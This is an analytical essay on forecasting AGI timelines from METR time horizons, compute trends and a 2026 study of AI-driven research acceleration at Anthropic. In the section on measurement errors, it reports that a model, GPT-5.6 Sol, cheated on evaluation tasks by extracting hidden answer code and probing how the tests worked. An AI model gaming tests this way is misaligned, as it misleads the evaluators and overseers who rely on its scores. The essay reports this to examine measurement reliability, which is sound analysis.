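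Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions and people who did badly didn't have noticeably different views on the risks of the next century.

Even a large miss should change long-term probabilities only modestly. Experts gave the Mathematical Olympiad result an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. For AGI by 2030, they gave 9% and 1%, respectively. Weighting the two groups equally gives a 5% chance of AGI by 2030. After the Olympiad result, the experts should get 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 2.3), or 79%, of the weight, which raises the chance of AGI to 7.3%. This calculation assumes that the group that was better at forecasting the Olympiad result is also better at forecasting AGI. Also, only five AI experts answered the AGI question.

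The AGI probabilities are also less firm than the benchmark forecasts. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that this would happen by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If a change of wording can reverse the order of two probabilities, a small revision in an AGI date may not mean much.

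The tournament's AGI question for 2030 will eventually test the two groups directly, but it may not show clearly which group forecasts better. If AGI arrives by then, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did (9% against 1%). If it doesn't, the superforecasters will have done only slightly better, with 99% on the correct outcome against the experts' 91%.

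## How can a recent jump in capability mislead a forecast?

Todd's benchmark forecasts were too low because he gave only half weight to a speed-up that then continued. A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake by extending a jump that won't happen again or that came from the test rather than the models. Even if a trend is real and lasting, dating AGI from it requires assumptions about the work the test leaves out, the money and chips behind the trend, and the score that would count as AGI.

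### One-off gains

Suppose AI's time horizon normally doubles every six months, but halfway through a two-year record a new technique quadruples it once. The record contains six doublings, four from the steady trend and two from the technique, so the horizon seems to double every four months. A forecaster who needs seven more doublings will expect them to take 28 months, but they will take 42. Fitting a line by least squares, the usual method, makes the error worse. The jump in the middle steepens the line as much as three extra doublings of steady growth would, so the apparent doubling time falls to 3.4 months.

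Reasoning models may have been a jump of this kind. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, within the period over which METR measured an 89-day doubling time. OpenAI has since published measurements of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning. But Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

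Growth did not slow once the leading models could all reason, although it should have if reasoning had been a one-off gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. But developers may have spread a one-off gain over several years by spending more and more on reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown for this reason, which would take growth back towards the roughly threefold annual pace of the years before 2024.

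The slowdown had not come by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that horizons in METR's update that month were doubling every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week means 40 hours, the horizon has doubled about every four months since Opus 4.6, although METR changed its tasks in between. Pretraining had also started to improve again, and TheZvi describes the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as huge.

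Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows the risk of giving recent data too little weight. As she explains on Planned Obsolescence, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace was real, and gave a 20% chance of a horizon above about 40 hours. If the report about GPT-6 Astra is right, AI had reached about 40 hours by September.

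The trend at Anthropic is harder to interpret. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi writes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, which a company can only do once.

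### S-curves that look exponential

Modis's point that an early S-curve can pass for an exponential applies to AI too. If E is the value that the exponential has reached and L is the ceiling, the S-curve's value is

E ÷ (1 + E/L)

The table assumes a time horizon that starts at about four hours and doubles every four months, and an S-curve with a ceiling of 64 hours.

| Month | Exponential | S-curve |
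|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 8 | 16 hours | 13 hours |
| 16 | 64 hours | 32 hours |
| 20 | 128 hours | 43 hours |
| 24 | 256 hours | 51 hours |

METR says its horizon estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for recent models. With errors of that size, a single measurement can't distinguish the exponential from the S-curve until month 16, when the S-curve is halfway to its ceiling. By month 24, the exponential is five times as high as the S-curve. A forecaster can therefore miss the start of a slowdown but should notice it before long.

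Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve was steepest on June 6, 2025, which contradicts METR's claim that any such turning point lies far in the future. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues admit that this comparison isn't fair. They minimized errors in the horizons themselves, so the few longest horizons mattered most, while METR minimized errors on a logarithmic scale.

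Later models have ruled out the simple S-curve, which is steepest halfway to its ceiling. If the steepest point was in the spring of 2025, when the best model, o3, had a horizon of about two hours on METR's later set of tasks, the ceiling should be roughly four hours. Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, reached 12 hours, and even the bottom of METR's range for it, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

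Ge and colleagues also proposed a more flexible model, which multiplies a system's basic ability by its reasoning ability to get its capability. Each ability follows its own S-curve. If both double every year, capability quadruples each year. When one levels off, capability only doubles each year, and when both do, it stops growing. They estimated that basic ability passed its steepest point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until early July 2026 and then levels off.

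GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is evidence against that plateau, but only a few months of data bear on it. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show only that a plateau was plausible, and they said a new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning could prevent it. Their model can't help a forecaster estimate the chance of such a breakthrough. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale with accelerating and saturating curves. It concludes that the data provide little evidence for any one of them over the others, so the result depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

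Critics have also dismissed steep curves too early. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. A reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose superexponential curve reached four hours by the end of that year, because an eightfold rise in a few months seemed impossible. By Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was only a few months early. Some of the rise came from a change in METR's tasks, which also lengthened GPT-5's measured horizon.

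### Errors in the measurements

METR has few tasks at some lengths, so a handful of results near the 50% point can determine an AI's time horizon. In METR's original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because it never succeeded on tasks of two to four hours. *How to game the METR plot* gives this example and objects to people drawing large conclusions about AGI from just 14 samples.

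Longer horizons made this problem worse. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. METR's David Rein, quoted in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls the measurement "extremely noisy." The central estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

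Cheating can distort a result even more. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal how the tests worked. Its time horizon is 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating is scored. That is a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

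Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's memory and tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with one harness and 99.9% with another. A forecaster who compared an older model's score on the first harness with Astra's score on the second would mistake the effect of a better harness for progress in the model.

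Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR's human times come from a small, biased sample of its peers. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts lengthens horizons by 28% to 47%. But such errors hardly affect the doubling time if they stay constant.

An error that grows with task length or with each new model would change the slope. If newer models cheat more often and METR counts the cheating as success, progress would look faster than it is. If METR recruited better programmers for its harder tasks, they would finish sooner and make those tasks look easier than they are. Recent horizons would then be too short, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this because METR has not published the necessary data.

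The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, also questioned whether the time tasks take humans could predict which ones AI would complete. A METR researcher replied on Marcus's blog that the correlation was imperfect but fairly strong. Fithian's statistical reanalysis supports this, although it found that METR had to use an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29% of the tasks. Fithian doesn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

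### Reliability

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. Extending METR's formula to those success rates with the values for Opus 4.6 reduces a 12-hour horizon at 50% to about five minutes at 95% and 20 seconds at 99%.

These figures, however, are estimates from a fitted curve. METR warns that the curve has too few parameters to fit short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can flatten and lower the model's 80% horizon, even though the model does no worse on short tasks. The true 99% horizon could be much longer than 20 seconds.

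People don't succeed 99% of the time on long tasks either, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI with the success rates of METR's human testers at each task length. It suggests that AI will match people on these tasks in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR gives this comparison little weight because the testers had poor incentives to finish long tasks. If they gave up on tasks they could have completed, AI would seem to match people earlier than it really does.

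### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Many jobs also lack the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to fix problems in real software projects. Its fixes passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed a sample of them, none was ready to use.

Newer models have improved but still struggle with open-ended research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people had spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and calculated the budget below which each was cheaper than a person. These budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved training speed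 by about 1% and 1.5%.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares benchmark forecasts with data from inside AI companies. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on Epoch AI's capability index and METR's horizons are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100.

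OpenAI's published success rates provide a rough check. The table shows METR's formula fitted to them, with tasks of two to four hours counted as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result matches Naam's 16 minutes, though partly by luck, because the table doesn't include his adjustment. The 80% figures are the least certain, since they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those it was fitted to, but they support his claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

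Part of the gap that Naam found arises because METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the task. Naam acknowledges that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If that explains a factor of ten, the remaining gap at OpenAI is a factor of 3.3, or about seven months of progress. Naam also notes that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings, which would take just over two years at four months each.

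The slow growth of the 80% horizon is harder to explain away. If OpenAI's staff give the agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate can stay level while ability rises, but the company's figures don't show how large this effect is. Success also depends on the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

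### Limits on money and computing power

Past trends in AI capability have relied on rapidly growing inputs. In the figures that Crox used to check Cotra's model, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about three. If developers stopped adding computing power and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow only threefold a year, which is 46% of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. If growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, a doubling time of four months would become almost nine, and seven doublings would take five years instead of 28 months. The delay could be longer, because researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms.

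Some of the recent growth in spending can't last. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the figure to nearly $800,000 a day. Anthropic's revenue, which helps pay for its computing power, was about $65 billion a year in September and had been growing tenfold annually. Three more years of tenfold growth would take it to $65 trillion, more than half the current output of the world economy.

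Marcus calls this kind of extrapolation the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after a parent who extends a newborn's growth rate into adulthood. He applied the name to a forecast that Anthropic would earn $2 trillion in 2030. But the company would need to grow only about 2.2-fold a year to go from $65 billion in September 2026 to an annual rate of $2 trillion by the end of 2030. The forecast may still be far too optimistic, but it already assumes that growth will slow sharply.

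Reinforcement learning could reach a limit sooner. Suppose it uses 10% of a developer's computing power, and its use grows tenfold a year while the developer's total grows threefold. In just under two years, it would use all of that computing power, and after that it could grow no faster than the total. Long before then, it would leave too little for pretraining and for customers. These numbers are invented, but they show why *METR Time Horizons* predicts the slowdown so soon.

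Showing that a limit exists is easier than predicting when it will start to matter. Ge and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that pretraining had reached a plateau because making models larger cost too much, but OpenAI's later models improved on that measure. Falling costs also eased the shortage of chips for thinking time that worried people in 2025. Ord's argument that reinforcement learning is inefficient is still a good reason to expect further gains to become expensive, but so far developers have been able to pay for gains or find cheaper ones.

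Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration that forecasters attribute to AI. If they are right, progress will slow when spending does, unless AI can replace the missing inputs. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that METR's findings at Anthropic rule out the strongest claims about shortages of computing power, but that shortages could still slow research later.

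### Nobody knows which score would mean AGI

Even with a perfect trend line, a forecaster would still need to know where on it to put AGI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether a ten-point gain on a benchmark represents the same improvement at the bottom as at the top. Replacing each time horizon with its logarithm would turn exponential growth into linear growth without changing the models. Lewis concludes that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" need a scale with equal units, which doesn't exist.

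This criticism is weaker when the target is a particular ability. A forecast that AI will complete half of METR's 100-hour tasks by a certain date can be right or wrong whatever scale the forecaster uses. The criticism is stronger for AGI, because nobody has established that a system with a 100-hour horizon, or even a 10,000-hour one, could do most jobs. When METR published its original study, many readers took its forecast of month-long software tasks within five years to mean AGI within five years. Second Thoughts objected that METR had tested AI on the kinds of work AI does best.

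Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, suggests that AI may improve unusually fast at software because developers can produce large amounts of practice material with answers that a computer can check. Second Thoughts compares this with manufacturing, where wind turbine prices have fallen more slowly than solar panel prices. AGI needs every essential skill, so the slowest to develop determines the date. If coding and research judgment each need seven more doublings, and coding doubles every four months but judgment only once a year, AI will master coding in 28 months and judgment in seven years. A forecaster who extends only the coding trend will be almost five years too early, unless AI that can code also helps researchers improve its judgment faster.

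## Should AI's help in building AI bring the dates forward?

When AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a forecaster who extends the old trend gets a date that is too late. Kurzweil made the same argument about tools that help people build better tools, but here AI is both the tool and the product. Forecasters long had to estimate the size of the effect from staff surveys and models of research. In November 2026 METR published an estimate based on one AI company's internal data, and within a week the AI Futures Project had moved its dates earlier by a year or more.

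### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and the company's own analyses of how much AI was helping. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

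The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

A ratio like this depends on when the fast period begins. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two estimates that Anthropic made in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview was its newest model. Growth had risen by a factor of 1.86 (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 (from 15.7 to 67.4) if it began with Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends on a jump between two models released two months apart. The next model, Opus 4.7, fell within the margin of error of the old trend, so at that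 point Mythos Preview could have been a lucky one-off.

By the autumn METR had much more evidence, and several models above the old trend are much harder to dismiss than one. The evidence included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the unreleased models account for METR's higher figure.

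METR says it may have overestimated the speed-up, because the AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace for those years would have been 25% faster, the same scores would show a speed-up of about 1.5 times instead of 1.9. But METR may also have underestimated the speed-up, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

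Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's original report of about 100 pages. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that even researchers who saw the redacted evidence could interpret it in several ways.

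### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that Anthropic had not increased the computing power it used for training any faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. But it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

Reasoning models are one possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. But OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, so they were already contributing during most of METR's baseline period and can't easily explain why progress doubled after October 2025. Naam's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors fits the timing better. It would also mean that the industry's fastest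 company sped up less than Anthropic did.

A doubling of overall progress is a bigger change than it sounds. In the figures Crox used to check Cotra's model, better algorithms supplied about 46% of the growth in effective compute, and more computing power supplied the rest. If Anthropic's progress had the same mix and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve 3.2 times as fast to double the total:

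0.54 + 0.46 × 3.2 ≈ 2

METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising. It reasoned that progress depends heavily on growth in computing power and that research has diminishing returns, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to cause one.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought and because a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and framing, and because such questions are hard to answer accurately. In a separate METR survey, 349 technical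 workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but METR advises skepticism even about those figures (METR, *Featured Research*).

METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase means coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so output would double if each doubling of code raised output by 26%. The argument holds only if AI-written code is as good and as concise as the older code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

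*My picture of the present in AI*, written in the spring, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, gives lower estimates. It puts the speed-up in research engineering at a factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on overall progress would have been smaller. These estimates are compatible with METR's if AI's contribution grew quickly between spring and autumn, but the two sources measure different things, so comparing them can't show how quickly it grew.

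### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's findings into an AI-driven pace of 1.7 times the historical one. A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and adding 80% of that to the original pace of 1 gives 1.72. METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 give 1.24 and 2.6, so the 1.7 is very uncertain even if the 80% is right.

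In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up progress this much until about five months later, in the spring of 2027. When Lifland and colleagues describe reality as "5 months ahead" of the scenario, they mean this speedup, not AI's abilities. In August the group had estimated, from a much broader set of predictions, that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. The table compares this with the medians from August. An SAR has to do everything an Automated Coder (AC) does and more, so a forecaster's date for SAR can't be earlier than their date for AC.

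| Forecaster | AC, August | SAR, August | SAR, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | around the end of 2028 | 2027 |
| Halstead | January 2029 | January 2029 or later | 2027 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | January 2030 or later | 2027 |

Lifland moved his date at least two years earlier in under three months. The authors gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, the milestone they treat as AGI, would arrive before 2028. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, which is later than the group now expects an SAR.

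The group used several methods to get a date for SAR.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how many research tasks AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in software research from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of AI's help exponentially | mid-2028 |
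| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research-taste, automation and staff-report methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late. Staff may overstate how much AI helps them, which would make the staff-report date too early. The group also used a simple model by Tom Davidson, which gives 2027 if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on recent data from the same company.

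The full model gives the earliest date and is the hardest to interpret. The group ran the model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. Even in Kokotajlo's version, which was the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of runs had reached that speed.

Those runs come mostly from inputs that make the feedback loop strong, so they predict rapid progress afterwards. That is reasonable if the model is right and its inputs were too cautious. But if Anthropic sped up for a reason the model leaves out, the surviving runs match the present only by accident and will overestimate later progress. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the date moved later when they required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November. The forecast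 therefore depends on how quickly AI's contribution has been growing, for which there is even less evidence than for its present size.

### A forecast that was ten years away

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in ten years because she assumes progress will continue at its old pace. If AI doubles that pace once and the new pace holds, she should expect AGI in five years. With METR's low and high figures for the speed-up, 1.3 and 3, she should expect it in 7.7 or 3.3 years respectively. If the doubled pace lasts only two years before the old one returns, she should expect it in eight years.

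A feedback loop that keeps strengthening has a much larger effect. The size of that effect depends on λ + φ, which must be above 1 for a runaway. Suppose the technology doubled every year at the old pace, ten doublings remain, and the next one will take six months.

| λ + φ | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 months | 11 months | 7 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
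| 1.1 | 6 months | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 1.25 | 6 months | 1.3 months | 2.6 years |

The table assumes that AI does all the research and that the company adds no people or computing power. Adding either would shorten the wait in every row. In all four rows, progress starts at twice its earlier pace, so a forecaster who knows only the current pace can't tell whether AGI is seven years away or less than three.

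A loop can produce METR's result without being close to a runaway. Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 1, and people's research effort grows steadily. Progress then settles at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 2 times the growth rate of that effort. If AI adds a loop with a strength of 0.2, the total strength rises to 0.7, and progress gradually settles at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 3.3 times that growth rate. This is 1.7 times the old pace, but the total strength is still well below the 1 that a runaway requires.

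The actual speed-up happened too fast to be this kind of slow adjustment. A sudden spread of good coding agents would explain it better, because it would immediately raise effective research effort. But if φ is below 1, that boost fades as ideas get harder to find, unless AI keeps adding research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues report values of φ well below 1, so AI would have to make up the difference for a runaway to occur. The loop would have to be stronger than 0.2 if φ is 0.8, as the chip record implies, and stronger than 3.1 if φ is −2.1, the value for the whole US economy. Naam doubts that AI is near the threshold and argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger.

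The best test is whether the pace keeps rising while people and computing power grow no faster than before. An acceleration from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November would be a very steep rise, but companies were also spending far more on running AI agents during those months. A company that doubles its number of agents may speed up its research even if the agents haven't improved, and it can't keep doubling them for long.

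### What could stop the loop

Research includes steps that faster coding doesn't shorten. Suppose people spend six weeks of a ten-week project writing code and analyzing results, and the other four waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the six weeks of work 12 times as fast, the project takes four and a half weeks, so research is 2.2 times as fast. If AI then becomes a hundred times as fast as people, the project still takes just over four weeks, and research is only about 2.5 times as fast as at the start.

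These numbers are invented, but they show how Anthropic's staff could honestly report a twelvefold gain while the company's progress only doubled, and how that doubling could be most of the gain available. For the forecaster who expected AGI in ten years, a 2.5-fold limit on the speedup means it would still take at least four years, however good the coding agents get.

AI could ease this limit, however, by designing experiments that need less computing power, stopping bad ones early, or choosing better ones. Anthropic can also buy more chips. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is evidence against an imminent stall, but METR said that its understanding had changed several times as it received more information and that it wasn't confident in its assessment.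 Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks. A 12-month outlook also matters for a forecast of SAR in 2027, but not for one that puts AGI in the 2030s.

People could be a bottleneck too. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helped researchers and rarely made fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. If AI keeps needing people to choose directions and interpret results, Tadepalli's limit applies, and that work caps the speed of research.

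One of the biggest uncertainties in the 2027 forecast is how good AI already is at choosing research directions. In the median run that survived the AI Futures Project's filter, AI had matched the median researcher at this by September 2026. Yet the models in METR's November update didn't produce a single useful test design. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since those were public models and Anthropic had better ones internally. But if AI is still much worse than a typical researcher at choosing directions, the surviving runs start from too high a level and their median date of February 2027 is too early.

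An older forecast based on much the same reasoning gives a later date. In February 2026, Kwa built a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model with eight parameters. It predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. He published it before Mythos Preview and METR's study, so it wasn't a reply to the November forecasts, but it shows how far opinion moved in nine months among people using similar models.

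### Had forecasters been too slow to react?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog TheZvi, changed his expectations only slightly after reading METR's report. He was more surprised that others, including METR's own team, were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz thinks that people who made large revisions were probably right to do so, but that their need to revise showed they had made a mistake earlier.

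His best evidence is that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks before METR's report. He also points out that employees of AI companies had long warned that progress was about to accelerate, and that outsiders should have expected internal data to support those warnings.

The charge is fair when applied to anyone who read the September estimate and kept a forecast that depended on a lower one. It is less fair when applied to the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, which came out before that estimate. Anthropic's public statements at the time were also more cautious. In its August risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).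 METR, which also read a private version, later concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic has also set a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. METR's Cotra went further in November, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

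Outside forecasters could not have known in August what METR learned by October, so part of their revision was a response to disclosure rather than to new developments. When companies keep their best models private for months, public forecasts may stay unchanged and then jump, even if progress inside the companies is steady.

Forecasters also risk overreacting. Lifland and colleagues called METR's report the biggest single influence on their new dates. They published their revision five days after the report because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that their modeling might contain errors. METR's central estimate is 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so a forecaster who treats it as exactly 2 will be too confident in any dates based on it.

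### If companies or governments slow down

The AI Futures Project argues that companies should pause or slow down, ideally followed by an international agreement. Its dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they are partly a warning about what will happen without one.

A reader who thinks a slowdown is possible has to move the dates later. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond then. The overall chance of SAR by the end of 2027 is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, so this person's median falls after 2027 even though they accept the no-slowdown forecast.

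Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace on September 12, while METR was still working at the company. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed one. METR's estimate for October shows no sign that Anthropic had slowed by then, but only a few weeks had passed since Amodei's call. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a financial reason to keep improving its models.

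How much time a slowdown would add depends on the strength of the loop. For the forecaster who expected AGI in ten years, returning to the pace of 2024 and 2025 would restore the ten years, while holding the pace at its present level would give five. If λ + φ is 1, holding the pace adds no time, because the pace would have stayed level anyway. If it is 1.25, AGI would otherwise arrive in 2.6 years, so holding the pace would nearly double the time left.
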